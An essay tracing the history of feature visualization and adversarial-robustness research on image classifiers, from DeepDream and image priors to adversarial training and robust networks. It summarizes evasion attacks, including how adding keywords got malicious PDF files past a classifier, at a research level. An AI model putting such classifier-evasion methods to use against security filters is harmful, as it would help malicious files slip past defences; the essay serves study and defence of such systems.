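In the same month, *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) presented the Google technique that became known as DeepDream. The researchers reported that starting from noise and searching for an image the network classifies as a banana does not work very well by itself, but does work with a prior that requires neighbouring pixels to be correlated. They were surprised that networks trained only to tell images apart contain so much of the information needed to generate them. The technique can also start from a photograph and amplify whatever a whole layer already detects in it, so that a cloud that looks slightly like a bird becomes a detailed bird.

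*Feature Visualization* credits this work with introducing two further priors, jitter and the use of multiple scales. Jitter shifts the image at random before each step. A fine pattern that works only when it lines up exactly with the filter positions stops working when the image moves by a pixel, while a large shape is hardly affected. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) describes a version that optimizes a different 227 × 227 region of a 272 × 272 pixel canvas at each step. A multi-scale search optimizes a small image, enlarges it and continues, so the large shapes form before the details.

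In the best-known finding from *Inceptionism*, images optimized for the dumbbell class showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. The prior, a preference for correlated neighbouring pixels, could not have produced the arms, so they must have come from the network. Mordvintsev and colleagues suggested that the network had perhaps never been shown a dumbbell without an arm. Anyone with the training photographs could check this explanation, which makes the result more useful than a picture that only confirms what the viewer expects.

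Researchers still use these simple priors. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) combines decay, total variation, jitter and clipping to visualize the classes of Inception-V3, a later convolutional network.

### How a penalty can transform the picture

A small example shows why priors make optimized images harder to interpret. Suppose that every image is a mixture of a smooth pattern, in the amount x₁, and a noisy one, in the amount x₂. The class score is w·x with w = (1, 5), so the network is five times as sensitive to the noisy pattern. The search maximizes

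w·x − ½·Σ_i λ_i·x_i²

where λ_i is the penalty on pattern i. The best amount of each pattern is x_i = w_i/λ_i.

| Penalties (smooth, noisy) | Smooth pattern | Noisy pattern | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 5 | 26 |
| (1, 100) | 1 | 0.05 | 1.25 |

Both rows use the same network. With equal penalties, noise dominates the picture. With unequal penalties, the smooth pattern is 20 times as strong as the noise, and a viewer would conclude that the network responds mainly to smooth shapes. This second picture also has a much lower class score than the first.

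Mahendran and Vedaldi note that total variation with β = 2 amounts to a penalty on high frequencies. This penalty is about 100 times as large for stripes that alternate every pixel as for equally strong stripes that repeat every 32 pixels.

In this example, multiplying each amount by its penalty recovers the weights. This correction does not work for a deep network, because its response to one pattern depends on the rest of the image. Still, if the smooth pattern's weight were zero, the pattern would not appear, however small its penalty. A penalty that treats each pattern separately can hide a pattern the network responds to, but it cannot add one the network does not respond to.

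### A learned generator

A learned prior can add such things. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016), Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues replaced the hand-designed penalties with a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers (a code) into an image. The generator came from earlier work by Dosovitskiy and Brox, who had trained it to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the activations in one layer of CaffeNet. A second network, trained at the same time to distinguish the reconstructions from real photographs, pushed the generator to make them realistic.

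The search then changes the code y instead of the pixels:

maximize Φ_h(G(y)) − λ·||y||

G(y) is the image that the generator draws from the code, and Φ_h is the activation of the chosen unit h. Each step works as follows:

1. The generator draws an image from the current code.
2. The classifier computes the unit's activation for that image.
3. Backpropagation carries the gradient from the unit through the image and the generator to the code.
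4. The program moves the code along the gradient and keeps each number within a range typical of real photographs.

The weights of both networks stay fixed. The resulting images look almost like photographs. One, for instance, shows a single table lamp in the middle of the picture. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that even the last layer of a classifier captures much global structure. This contradicts the suggestion in the fooling-images paper that networks learn discriminative features and often ignore the structure of whole objects.

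The small example shows how a generator could mislead. Suppose the two patterns are a jaguar's spots and its legs, and the class score has weights (1, 0), so the legs do not affect the score. With equal, separate penalties, the search draws only spots, in the amounts (1, 0). If the generator can only draw spots and legs in equal amounts, because every animal in its training photographs had both, the best picture is (½, ½). Half of that picture is legs, even though they do not affect the score.

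Nguyen and colleagues also compared generators trained on different layers of CaffeNet. Codes from the convolutional layers typically produced repeated fragments, while codes from the fully connected layers produced much more coherent objects. The classifier was the same throughout, so the difference came from the generator. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that each number in a convolutional code controls only a small region, so the search has to coordinate many regions with no information about, for example, whether the picture should contain one robin or four. If so, the fragments may show the limits of the search rather than those of the classifier. By the same reasoning, a coherent object in the picture does not prove that the classifier's response depends on one.

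### A spectrum from noise to photographs

*Feature Visualization* arranges these methods on a spectrum from weak to strong priors. At one end there is no prior, and the search finds adversarial patterns. At the other, the researcher picks photographs from a dataset. Between them lie frequency penalties such as blurring, random transformations such as jitter, and learned priors. Weak priors avoid misleading correlations, but their images have less to do with how people use the network. Strong priors give more realistic images but may include things that merely tend to appear alongside what the unit responds to. Olah and colleagues warn that with learned priors, it may be unclear what came from the network and what came from the prior.

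For their own images, they avoided learned priors. At each step they shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again. They also used preconditioning, which changes the coordinates of the search. The program represents the image as a sum of waves, rescaled so that coarse and fine waves have equal energy in natural images, and makes a similar correction for colours. Following the gradient in these coordinates favours large shapes but does not change which image has the highest activation.

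Olah and colleagues could not tell whether preconditioning only speeds up the search or also acts as a prior. The images were still improving after very many steps, so the search had not reached its end point. But preconditioning reduced high frequencies even without any other prior. So a method can influence what the picture shows even if its formula contains no penalty.

### The jaguar's spots and its legs

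A classifier that learns only discriminative features might recognize jaguars by their spots and ignore their four legs, and then no search could recover a whole jaguar. Yosinski and colleagues proposed instead that the earlier priors had been too weak. The priors they used, decay and blurring, contain no information about animals, yet the resulting pictures of beetles had structure spanning more than 100 pixels. They inferred that the weights encode the jaguar's spots and, to some extent, its legs. A year later, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune revised a conclusion of their own 2014 paper. They wrote that fooling images had led scientists to conclude that networks ignore global structure, and that the newer pictures showed the opposite.

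The main objection is that researchers chose their settings because the pictures looked good. Yosinski and colleagues picked four settings out of 300 by eye and hand-picked some of the published images, though they also published a picture for every convolutional channel. Mahendran and Vedaldi chose the strength of their prior partly by eye. For the generator, Nguyen and colleagues kept the settings that produced the highest-quality images, and they found no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognizable its picture was. If researchers choose a method partly because its pictures are recognizable, getting recognizable pictures from it is weak evidence about the network.

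But selection cannot explain the differences between classes, because the same few settings produced the pictures for all 1000 of them. As with the evolved fooling images, those differences must come from the network.

The arrangement of the parts is less certain. Mahendran and Vedaldi used total variation and jitter to make class images for AlexNet and two other networks. They could easily identify parts of the target objects, but the pictures were "fragmented and scrambled". They also visualized units in the convolutional layers without hand-picking them, and found that many of the patterns had no clear meaning.

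Methods that gave the search more help tended to produce more coherent objects. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, the search starts from the average of 15 similar training photographs, which supplies a rough layout and colours. The search often kept the overall colour layout but redrew much of the content. In one case, it turned a cut-open pepper into a whole one, and in others it changed the number of ostriches. Some results scored higher for another class than for the intended one. CaffeNet labelled two pictures made for "grocery store" as "custard apple" and "fig", with "grocery store" in second place. In those cases, the starting image and the prior kept the search within a type of scene that the network associates more strongly with another class.

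The 2015 reply therefore gives convincing evidence that an ordinary classifier has learned the parts of an animal, but much less convincing evidence that it has learned that a jaguar has four legs in the right places.

### Separating the network from the prior

Nguyen and colleagues separated the prior's contribution from the network's by using the same generator with three new networks. Each network learned 2000 classes, 1000 of ordinary ImageNet photographs and 1000 of altered versions. They altered the photographs by cutting them into quarters and shuffling the pieces for one network, swapping the colour channels for another, and blurring the images for the third. The pictures for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours and washed-out details, while those for the ordinary classes often looked normal. Since the generator had not changed, the differences must have come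 from the networks.

This is the best evidence from the period that a learned prior does not override the network's influence on the pictures. It is weaker evidence about ordinary classifiers, because the first network had to tell ordinary birds from cut-up birds, which made the arrangement of the parts a discriminative feature. A network trained only on ordinary photographs gains less from learning that arrangement. The experiment therefore shows that the method can reveal arrangement when a network uses it, but does not show that CaffeNet uses it. A useful further test would apply the generator to the patch-based classifiers of Brendel and Bethge, which cannot use arrangement. If the pictures still showed whole objects, their structure would have to come from the generator.

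A learned prior makes it harder to compare network designs. The generator worked best for CaffeNet, whose activations it had learned to invert. Its pictures were worse for GoogLeNet and worse still for ResNet-50, although both networks classify photographs more accurately than CaffeNet. Someone who compared only the pictures might wrongly conclude that CaffeNet had learned more about the objects.

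A simpler prior avoids this problem. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes an image as a sum of waves, fixes their strengths in advance and lets the search change only their positions. It searches this way for images that produce as little activation as possible near the end of nine ImageNet models. The results varied substantially with the models' architecture, training data and data augmentation, and the fixed wave strengths cannot explain these differences.

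The reverse experiment keeps the network fixed and changes the prior. *VITAL* (2025) adjusts an image so that its activations in the network resemble those of real reference photographs. Matching only the early layers of ResNet-50 mainly reproduces colours and textures, while matching deeper layers adds shape but also more high-frequency noise. With the same ResNet-50, a zero-shot classifier recognized 57.6% of the pictures made with five reference photographs per class and 66.6% of those made with 50. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) also describes a generative model's contribution as difficult to separate from the network's, and visualizes large modern networks without a strong prior of that kind.

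With a simple prior, one can sometimes infer where a feature of an image comes from. Mahendran and Vedaldi noticed large green areas in some inversions. Their prior rewards smoothness and treats all colour channels equally, so it does not favour green, and they attributed the colour to the networks. To make the same argument about a generator trained on more than a million photographs, one would have to know which colours it favours.

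Researchers can test hypotheses suggested by optimized images on real images, where the prior plays no part, and in two studies the real images supported them. Yosinski and colleagues studied a channel that responded most strongly to dog faces. The nine training images that activated it most contained no flowers, but its optimized images showed hints of them. When the researchers pointed a camera at a blanket with flowers on it, the channel responded to the flowers. In *Feature Visualization*, the picture for one unit suggested the tops of dogs' heads. When Olah and colleagues generated several pictures and required them to differ, some had no eyes, and the common element seemed to be fur. The photographs that activated the unit included a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

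Some researchers later tried to do without an image prior, either by training the network to resist small changes or by changing how the search computes its direction. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025) take the second approach in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*. In an ordinary backward pass, a unit that sets negative values to zero either passes the gradient on or blocks it completely, and max pooling passes it only to the largest value. Their method lets part of the signal through in both cases, depending on how close the decision was. The forward pass is unchanged, so every class score stays the same.

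Ten steps towards "ostrich" added visible necks, eyes and beaks to photographs without ostriches. The ordinary gradient mostly produced noise under the same settings. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues had made AlexNet classify photographs as "ostrich" without visibly changing them. The new pictures suggest that standard classifiers also contain visible ostrich features, and that a search can find them without a penalty on high frequencies. The pictures also suggest that the all-or-nothing decisions in the backward pass contribute to the noise, which partly supports the 2017 explanation.

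However, the new method also involves choices. Without softening, it gives the ordinary gradient in networks of this type, so the improvement depends on the softening. Satkiewicz and colleagues set the strength of the softening by hand, choosing defaults that balance visual clarity against measured performance. The photographs also provide a natural background that a search from noise would have to create.

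Satkiewicz and colleagues tested the method in 60 paired comparisons with ordinary gradients, measuring how well an explanation matches the network's behaviour, how stable it is and whether it highlights the right region. The method did better in 46 comparisons and worse in seven, and seven were inconclusive. On a separate check of whether explanations for different classes differ, a five-step version of the search often did worse than its gradient counterpart. They suggest that the search reuses features that several classes share. If that is right, a beak that appears when the search targets "ostrich" may be evidence that the network responds to beaks, but not that it has a separate picture of an ostrich.

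## How far visualization and robustness research separated, 2015 to 2019

By 2017, researchers were using gradient steps on pixels for two different purposes. In feature visualization, the search looks for an image x that maximizes

a(x) − λ·R(x)

where a is the activation of the chosen unit and R is the penalty from an image prior. In an attack on a classifier, the search starts from a photograph x with the correct label y and looks for a change δ that maximizes

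J(θ, x + δ, y), subject to ||δ||∞ ≤ ε

Here J is the training loss, and the condition means that no pixel value may change by more than ε. The first search succeeds if a person can make sense of the picture, while the second can be judged without looking at the image, since it only requires the network to give a wrong answer.

The evidence only partly supports explaining this division as a reaction to the discoveries of 2013 to 2015. In this explanation, people who wanted to interpret networks learned to suppress the strange images, while people who worried about those images founded a separate field.

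### An attack derived from a visualization method

One early attack came directly from a method for interpreting classifiers. Golland (2001), in *Discriminative Direction for Kernel Classifiers*, had trained a classifier to tell schizophrenia patients from healthy people by the shape of the hippocampus, a part of the brain. Medical researchers could not learn from the classifier's output how the shapes differed, so Golland looked for a small change that would move a given shape towards the other class with as little irrelevant change as possible.

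The classifier was a support vector machine, which maps each input to a point in another space and separates the classes there with a flat boundary. A small change to the input moves that point by dz. Only the part of dz that lies along the boundary's weights w affects the answer, so Golland minimized the size of the rest:

||e||² = ||dz||² − (dz·w)²/||w||²

For two common types of support vector machine, the solution is the gradient of the classifier's output. In the hippocampus study, the resulting change was concentrated in the bulbous "head" of the structure.

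Biggio, Corona and colleagues credited Golland's technique as the inspiration for the gradient method they used to get malicious files past a classifier in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013). Starting from a malicious file x⁰, they altered it to minimize g(x), the classifier's score for "malicious", while keeping the altered file x within a fixed distance of x⁰. Their main test used PDF files, which the classifier judged by counting keywords. Removing keywords can break a file, but adding them is easy, and adding five to ten was almost always enough to evade a linear classifier. An attacker who had to train a substitute classifier on just 100 files did only slightly worse.

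Biggio and colleagues also altered handwritten digits, and here they ran into a problem that visualization researchers would meet too. When they changed a 3 until a linear classifier called it a 7, the result barely resembled a 7. They pointed out that a classifier's score contains no information about how likely an input is, so training hardly constrains the score in regions without data. Nguyen and colleagues gave much the same explanation for fooling images a year later. To keep the search near real data, Biggio and colleagues added a term that rewards similarity to known examples x_i of the target class:

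minimize g(x) − (λ/n)·Σ_i k((x − x_i)/h)

The function k is large when x is close to x_i, and h sets how close x must be. With λ = 10, the altered digit looked like a mixture of a 3 and a 7. The term works as an image prior, although its purpose was to help the attack succeed, not to make the picture readable.

The work of Szegedy and colleagues on imperceptible changes may also have started as an attempt at interpretation. According to a second-hand account in Chadha's *What are adversarial examples?* (2020), notes for a Stanford course, Szegedy wanted to understand how a convolutional network works and used gradient ascent to turn one object into another. This changed the network's answer but hardly altered the picture. In an interview published by Scale AI, Szegedy dates the discovery to 2011 and recalls setting the examples aside for almost two years. Zaremba then suggested a joint paper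 on various intriguing properties, but other contributors dropped out and the paper became mostly about adversarial examples. The random directions and the imperceptible changes therefore appeared in the same paper partly by chance, which makes it less surprising that readers soon treated them as separate subjects.

### A game with a bounded attacker

Research on attacks already had its own history and meetings. In *Wild Patterns* (2017), Biggio and Roli trace it to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few changes to the wording of a spam email could get it past a linear filter while leaving it readable. The machine-learning conference NIPS held a workshop on the subject in 2007, and AISec, a workshop on AI and security, reached its tenth edition in 2017. Biggio and Roli complain that deep-learning researchers dated the field to 2014 and rediscovered phenomena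 that others had already studied.

The idea of training against the worst possible attack was also older than adversarial examples for deep networks. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues could already cite work that treated the learner and the attacker as players with opposite goals. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this the standard way to describe adversarial training:

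min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{||δ||∞ ≤ ε} J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, to find the most damaging permitted change to each image. The outer minimum is the defender's, to choose weights θ that keep the average loss low even after those changes. Madry and colleagues approximated the inner maximum with projected gradient descent:

1. Start from a random point within the permitted range around the training image.
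2. Move every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Pull back any value that has moved more than ε from the original.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times.
5. Update the network's weights using the altered image.

On CIFAR-10, their network correctly classified about 87% of ordinary images and about 46% of images attacked with ε at 8/255 of the pixel range.

This gave the field a single number to improve, but that number is reliable only if the attack used to measure it is strong. Goodfellow (2018) described a common failure called gradient masking in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a keynote at a security workshop. A defence that masks gradients denies the attacker a useful gradient but leaves the boundary between classes where it was. Gradient attacks then fail, but images made to fool another network still work. Biggio and colleagues encountered an early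 case in their 2013 experiments on PDF files. Neural networks seemed much harder to evade than support vector machines, because the networks' scores were almost flat in places and the attack's search stopped there. The search started moving again when they added the term that pulls it towards legitimate files.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen more. Goodfellow thought the main difficulty was which side has to commit first. The defender can train on the attack and usually wins if the attacker commits first, but otherwise the attacker can adapt to the defence.

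Progress on the benchmark has been slow. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) raised accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images to 74%, using the same ε as Madry and colleagues but a stronger set of attacks. They predicted that accuracy would level off at about 90% with larger networks and more data. They estimated that people would also reach only about that accuracy, because some of the permitted changes alter what these tiny images show.

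### What the small bound was for

Goodfellow gives a practical reason for the limit ε on changes to an image. If the change is small enough, the original label still applies, so a program can score the test without a person having to decide what each changed image shows. The limit should therefore be as large as possible without changing the correct label, even if people can see the difference.

Goodfellow's comparison of distances between MNIST digits, which left out the 1s, also explains why researchers limited the change to each pixel instead of the total change. By straight-line distance, a particular 4 and 9 were only 2.83 apart, although random noise of length 4.8 left a 4 readable. A limit that allowed the noise would also allow the 4 to become a 9. By the largest change to any single pixel, the noise was 0.3 and the closest pair of different digits was 0.76 apart, so a limit between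 those values allows the noise but not the change of digit.

Goodfellow called this game the "drosophila" of adversarial machine learning, after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is convenient. It was good for basic research but did not model a real security problem. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), including Goodfellow, criticized the field on this point in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They argued that anyone who studies a set of rules in the name of security should offer at least one convincing example of an attack that fits those rules. Real attackers often have easier options than an invisible change. As Goodfellow noted in the keynote, they can find a single input that a system gets wrong and send it repeatedly.

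Goodfellow, who had coined the term "adversarial example", by then preferred a definition that covers any input someone designs to cause a mistake. One example was a photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model tagged only as "material". Fooling images also fit this definition, and they raise the hardest questions about feature visualization. The rules of the standard benchmark made robustness easy to measure, but they leave out fooling images because these have no nearby photograph from which to take a correct label.

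### The "enemy" of feature visualization

In 2017, *Feature Visualization* discussed the noise in optimized images under the heading "The Enemy of Feature Visualization". Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote that an unconstrained search ends in adversarial examples. They found these examples interesting, but wrote that "we need to somehow move past them" to understand how models work in real life.

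Suppressing the noise made the pictures readable, and Olah and colleagues published them for every channel of GoogLeNet. They could then study questions that noisy pictures could not help answer. For example, they added a unit for "black and white" to a unit for "mosaic" and got a black-and-white mosaic. For another unit, some pictures showed cats and foxes and others showed cars. They took such mixtures as a sign that single units may be the wrong thing to interpret.

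But they set aside the question of what the noise shows about the network. They described the noisy images as "kind of cheating", because they activate units in ways that do not occur in real life. They also reported that a long enough search without priors tends to show some of what a unit "genuinely detects", though the noise mostly hides it. By writing "genuinely", they assumed that the noise is not part of what the unit detects. That assumption could be wrong, because ordinary photographs may contain similar faint patterns that people overlook and a network uses.

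Stephen Casper, who works on both interpretability and attacks, raised this point in a 2023 interview with Filan, the host of the podcast AXRP. Casper cited evidence that networks use such patterns to classify ordinary images correctly, and called the patterns "kind of the enemy of interpretability". The 2017 article used nearly the same phrase, but the implication here is different, because if the patterns help a network classify photographs, a prior that removes them from the picture also removes part of the explanation. Casper added that the finding was old and well known, but that it does not usually come up in discussions of interpretability tools.

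### Fooling images as a detection problem

Fooling images also became part of a third line of work, on whether a program can recognize inputs unlike its training data. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tried a simple signal, the network's confidence in its top prediction. Like Goodfellow and colleagues before them, they found that an MNIST classifier is very confident about random noise, averaging 91%. They still showed that confidence can be useful for detection.

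The explanation lies in how they measured success. They calculated how often a randomly chosen familiar image receives a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, so guessing would score 50%. This score depends only on the order of the confidences, not on whether they make sense. If a network is 91% confident about every noise image and 99% confident about every digit, its confidence about the noise is absurd, but a threshold of 95% would still separate the two perfectly.

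In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) then used adversarial changes to help tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Before measuring the network's confidence, they reversed the purpose of the fast gradient sign method, moving every pixel slightly in the direction that raises confidence in the network's first choice. This tends to raise confidence more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. They also divided the class scores by a large constant before the softmax. In one test, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted fell from 34.7% to 4.3%.

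Nguyen and colleagues searched for images that would fool a particular network. Later detection tests usually take their unfamiliar images from another dataset, and nobody has optimized those images against the detector. Good results on such a test are weak evidence that the detector would catch fooling images, because a new search may defeat it, as one defeated the "fooling" class on MNIST.

### Evidence for a separation

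Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, used a map that groups scientific papers by their citations. The largest group on robustness contained 4,406 papers, almost all of them about adversarial examples. The largest on interpretability contained 3,521. The two most cited robustness papers were by Szegedy and colleagues and Goodfellow and colleagues. In interpretability, Zeiler and Fergus's 2013 paper had more than twice as many citations as the next most cited paper. The robustness groups contained almost no papers from before 2014 and grew quickly from about 2017.

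We would expect separate groups if the fields had moved apart, but the groups alone are weak evidence that they did. Papers in each group cite one another more than they cite outsiders, but many citations may still cross between the two. Many pairs of large topics would probably form separate groups too. A map of the literature around 2021 also cannot show when the separation began or whether the two subjects were ever one.

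People who worked in these fields also describe a gap. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than 300 works and called the literature connecting interpretability with robustness and several other subjects "relatively sparse". Casper told Filan that the space between interpretability and attacks was "very neglected", but he co-wrote that survey, so his is not an independent opinion. From the robustness side, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) said that researchers had been mostly preoccupied with security risks, and argued that the methods for finding attacks are also good tools for studying how a network divides up the space of images.

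### Possible causes

The discoveries of 2013 to 2015 clearly helped create robustness research, as ICLR recognized in its award to the 2013 paper. It is much less certain that they also drove visualization and robustness research apart. That is an inference from the order of events and a few remarks such as "move past them", and none of these researchers recalls abandoning one subject because of the strange images.

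Other causes could have produced the same separation. Security researchers had their own workshops years before anyone fooled AlexNet. Robustness researchers could also compete on a shared measure, while visualization researchers had no agreed way to tell whether one picture explained a network better than another. A student who wanted a measurable result would have had a reason to choose robustness even if fooling images had never existed.

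Law and funding may have helped to keep the subjects apart. Toner and Acharya found that the European Union was a close second to the United States in interpretability papers, with China much further behind. They suggest that the European privacy law of 2016 may have encouraged this work, because it seemed to give people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. The American defence research agency DARPA funded the subjects separately, through an explanation programme it started in 2017 and a robustness programme it announced in 2019. Both subjects were already growing by then, so the programmes could have reinforced the division but are very unlikely to have started it.

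### Work on both sides

Visualization and robustness researchers were always more closely connected than their papers suggest. Erhan and Fergus had contributed to both subjects by 2013. In 2017, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote that they could not have published *Feature Visualization* if Goodfellow had not handled its review process. They also borrowed a mathematical trick from research on adversarial examples, a field they knew well, though they chose to study something else.

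Casper told Filan that research on interpretability and research on attacks are "inextricably connected", for four reasons. Robust networks tend to be easier to interpret. Interpretability tools can help people design attacks. A successful attack reveals something about the network. And methods from both fields that work on a network's internal activations may be especially good at finding harmful behaviour that ordinary tests miss. These reasons concern the subjects themselves, so they are compatible with Casper's complaint that few people work on the connection.

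The second reason also suggests a way to test an explanation. Räuker and colleagues write that a picture that merely looks like something gives only a hypothesis about a unit. That hypothesis is more credible if a person can use the picture to predict which images the network will get wrong.

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) ran such a test in *Activation Atlas*. Their method draws a map of what a layer of GoogLeNet responds to:

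1. Run a million photographs through the network and record the layer's activations at one random position in each.
2. Arrange these lists of activations on a flat surface, with similar ones close together.
3. Divide the surface into a grid and average the activations in each cell.
4. Use feature visualization to make a picture for each average.

The pictures for "frying pan" and "wok" differed mostly in the shapes of the pans, as one would expect, but noodles also appeared among the pictures that counted towards "wok". The researchers therefore pasted noodles into a corner of frying-pan photographs, which fooled the network 45% of the time. Judging from the atlas, the network might also confuse the stitching on a baseball with a shark's teeth. Adding a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale changed the network's answer to "great white shark".

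The visualization led to a prediction about errors, and tests on photographs confirmed it. The 45% is hard to interpret without knowing how often other objects in the same corner would change the answer, and the researchers picked striking cases. Still, the experiment tested whether visualizations helped someone predict the network's behaviour, which neither readability nor accuracy under a bounded attack measures. Adding noodles would not count as an attack in the robustness benchmarks, because the change is plainly visible.

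## Robust networks and their recognizable optimized images, 2018 to 2025

In work from 2014 to 2017, image optimization produced recognizable pictures only with an image prior. In 2018 and 2019, researchers at MIT found that optimization needs no prior if the network was first trained to resist small adversarial changes. They described this as an unexpected benefit of robustness.

### From first-layer weights to gradients

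An early sign had come in 2014, when Goodfellow and colleagues compared the filters of an ordinary maxout network for handwritten digits with those of an adversarially trained one and found the second set "significantly more localized and interpretable". Filters that act directly on pixels can be viewed as images without a search or an image prior, so neither could have caused the difference. The same paper shows that the weights of an accurate ordinary classifier may mean little to a person. In the linear model that told 3s from 7s, the pattern of positive and negative weights had no visible connection with either digit.

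Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, visualized gradients instead of weights. For each image, they computed how the training loss would change with each pixel value, then displayed the result with no processing except scaling and clipping extreme values. The gradients looked like noise for standard networks but followed edges and other visible parts of the object for adversarially trained ones. This was true of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones such as "dog", "bird" and "insect".

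They then followed the gradient much further than an attack normally does. On Restricted ImageNet, the robust network had learned to resist changes of length 1 (measured as a straight-line distance), and the search could make changes of up to length 40. The search produced a noisy version of the original image when run on a standard network, but on a robust network the result often looked like a member of another class. Szegedy and colleagues had made a network classify a bus as an ostrich without visibly changing the image, whereas a search against a robust network usually has to make visible changes that resemble something.

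Tsipras and colleagues used an artificial problem to explain why standard training leads to fragile networks. Each example has a label y, either +1 or −1, one strong feature that equals y 95% of the time, and d weak features, each drawn from a Gaussian with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. If d is 10,000 and η is 0.03, a single weak feature barely predicts the label. But the average of all the weak features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label more than 99% of the time. Standard training rewards accuracy, so it favours the average over the strong feature.

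An attacker who can move every feature by 0.06 shifts that average to −0.03y, which makes the classifier wrong more than 99% of the time. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy on this problem has at most 19% accuracy under such an attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% with or without the attack. As in the linear account of 2014, many tiny changes add up, but here the same weights make the classifier both accurate and vulnerable.

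### Maximizing one unit without an image prior

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, applied activation maximization to robust networks. They worked with the last layer before the class scores, whose activations for image x form the list R(x). For a chosen unit i, they started from an image x₀ and looked for the change δ that maximizes

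R(x₀ + δ)_i

The formula contains no penalty, and the search took 200 gradient steps without blurring, jitter or a generator. The nominal limit of 1000 on the length of the change had no effect, because two valid colour images of 224 × 224 pixels are never more than about 388 apart.

They ran this search on a standard and a robust ResNet-50. The search easily raised the standard network's activations, but the resulting images mostly resembled the starting image or contained abstract patterns. The robust network's images contained recognizable features, and each unit produced the same kind of feature whether the search began from noise or an unrelated photograph. In 2009, Erhan and colleagues had found such agreement only on very small images.

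Engstrom and colleagues also compared the optimized images for two randomly chosen units with the test photographs that activated those units most. The same features appeared in both, so they are unlikely to be artifacts of the optimization.

They argued that image priors could not have achieved the same for standard networks. Olah and colleagues had reported that the units in GoogLeNet's last hidden layer did not seem to correspond to particularly meaningful ideas, even in well-regularized pictures. Pictures of VGG16 made with jitter and rotation looked better than those made without, but were much less clear than the robust network's. The VGG16 comparison is weaker evidence because the two networks differ in design as well as training, and no outside viewers rated the pictures.

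Making the networks robust also reduced their accuracy, especially on the full set of classes. The attacks in the table could change an image by a vector of length up to 3.

| ResNet-50 | Accuracy on test photographs | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, nine broad classes | 98.01% | 4.74% |
| Robust, nine broad classes | 92.39% | 81.91% |
| Standard, 1000 classes | 76.13% | 0.13% |
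| Robust, 1000 classes | 57.90% | 35.16% |

Engstrom and colleagues claim that their pictures come entirely from the model, with no added bias. That is true of the search, but they also describe adversarial training as a prior on what the network learns, because it makes the network ignore changes that people ignore. The human preference has therefore moved from the search into the training. The advantage is that the picture then reflects the network it came from, whereas a penalty in the search changes the picture without changing the network.

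### One classifier as an image generator

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, tested what kinds of images a robust network can be used to produce. To generate an image of a class, they sampled a blurry starting image from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the photographs of that class, then adjusted it by gradient descent to lower the network's loss for that class. With small variations, the same procedure filled in missing parts of photographs, sharpened small images and turned sketches into natural-looking pictures. They showed randomly selected examples, which removes one objection to the earlier visualizations, that the examples were hand-picked.

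Some of the layout and colour in the generated images came from the starting images, which already contained the average appearance of the class. The optimization produced the recognizable objects, even though the ImageNet classifier it used was only 45% accurate.

The two standard measures of image quality ranked the method and BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time, in opposite orders. On the Inception Score, which rewards images that another classifier labels confidently, the method got 259.0 and BigGAN 233.1. On the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated images with real ones and where lower is better, the method got 36.0 and BigGAN 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues' explanation was that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which transfer between classifiers, so the second classifier was likely to be confident about them too. Even when the images are recognizable,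 they may therefore contain patterns that make a classifier more confident without making the images look more realistic to a viewer.

They trained classifiers to tell horses from zebras and used them to turn images of one animal into the other. With one kind of robust training, the method did not give a meaningful translation, and they suspected that the classifier relied on backgrounds instead of the animals. This failure is a defect in image translation, but it is useful for learning what the classifier uses. An image prior that favoured whole animals might have hidden it.

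*Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) reports that a diffusion model generates better images when the gradients that steer it towards a class come from a robust classifier instead of a standard one.

### Useful patterns that people cannot see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that the imperceptible patterns in adversarial examples are real evidence about the class, and that standard networks learn to use them because they help classify photographs.

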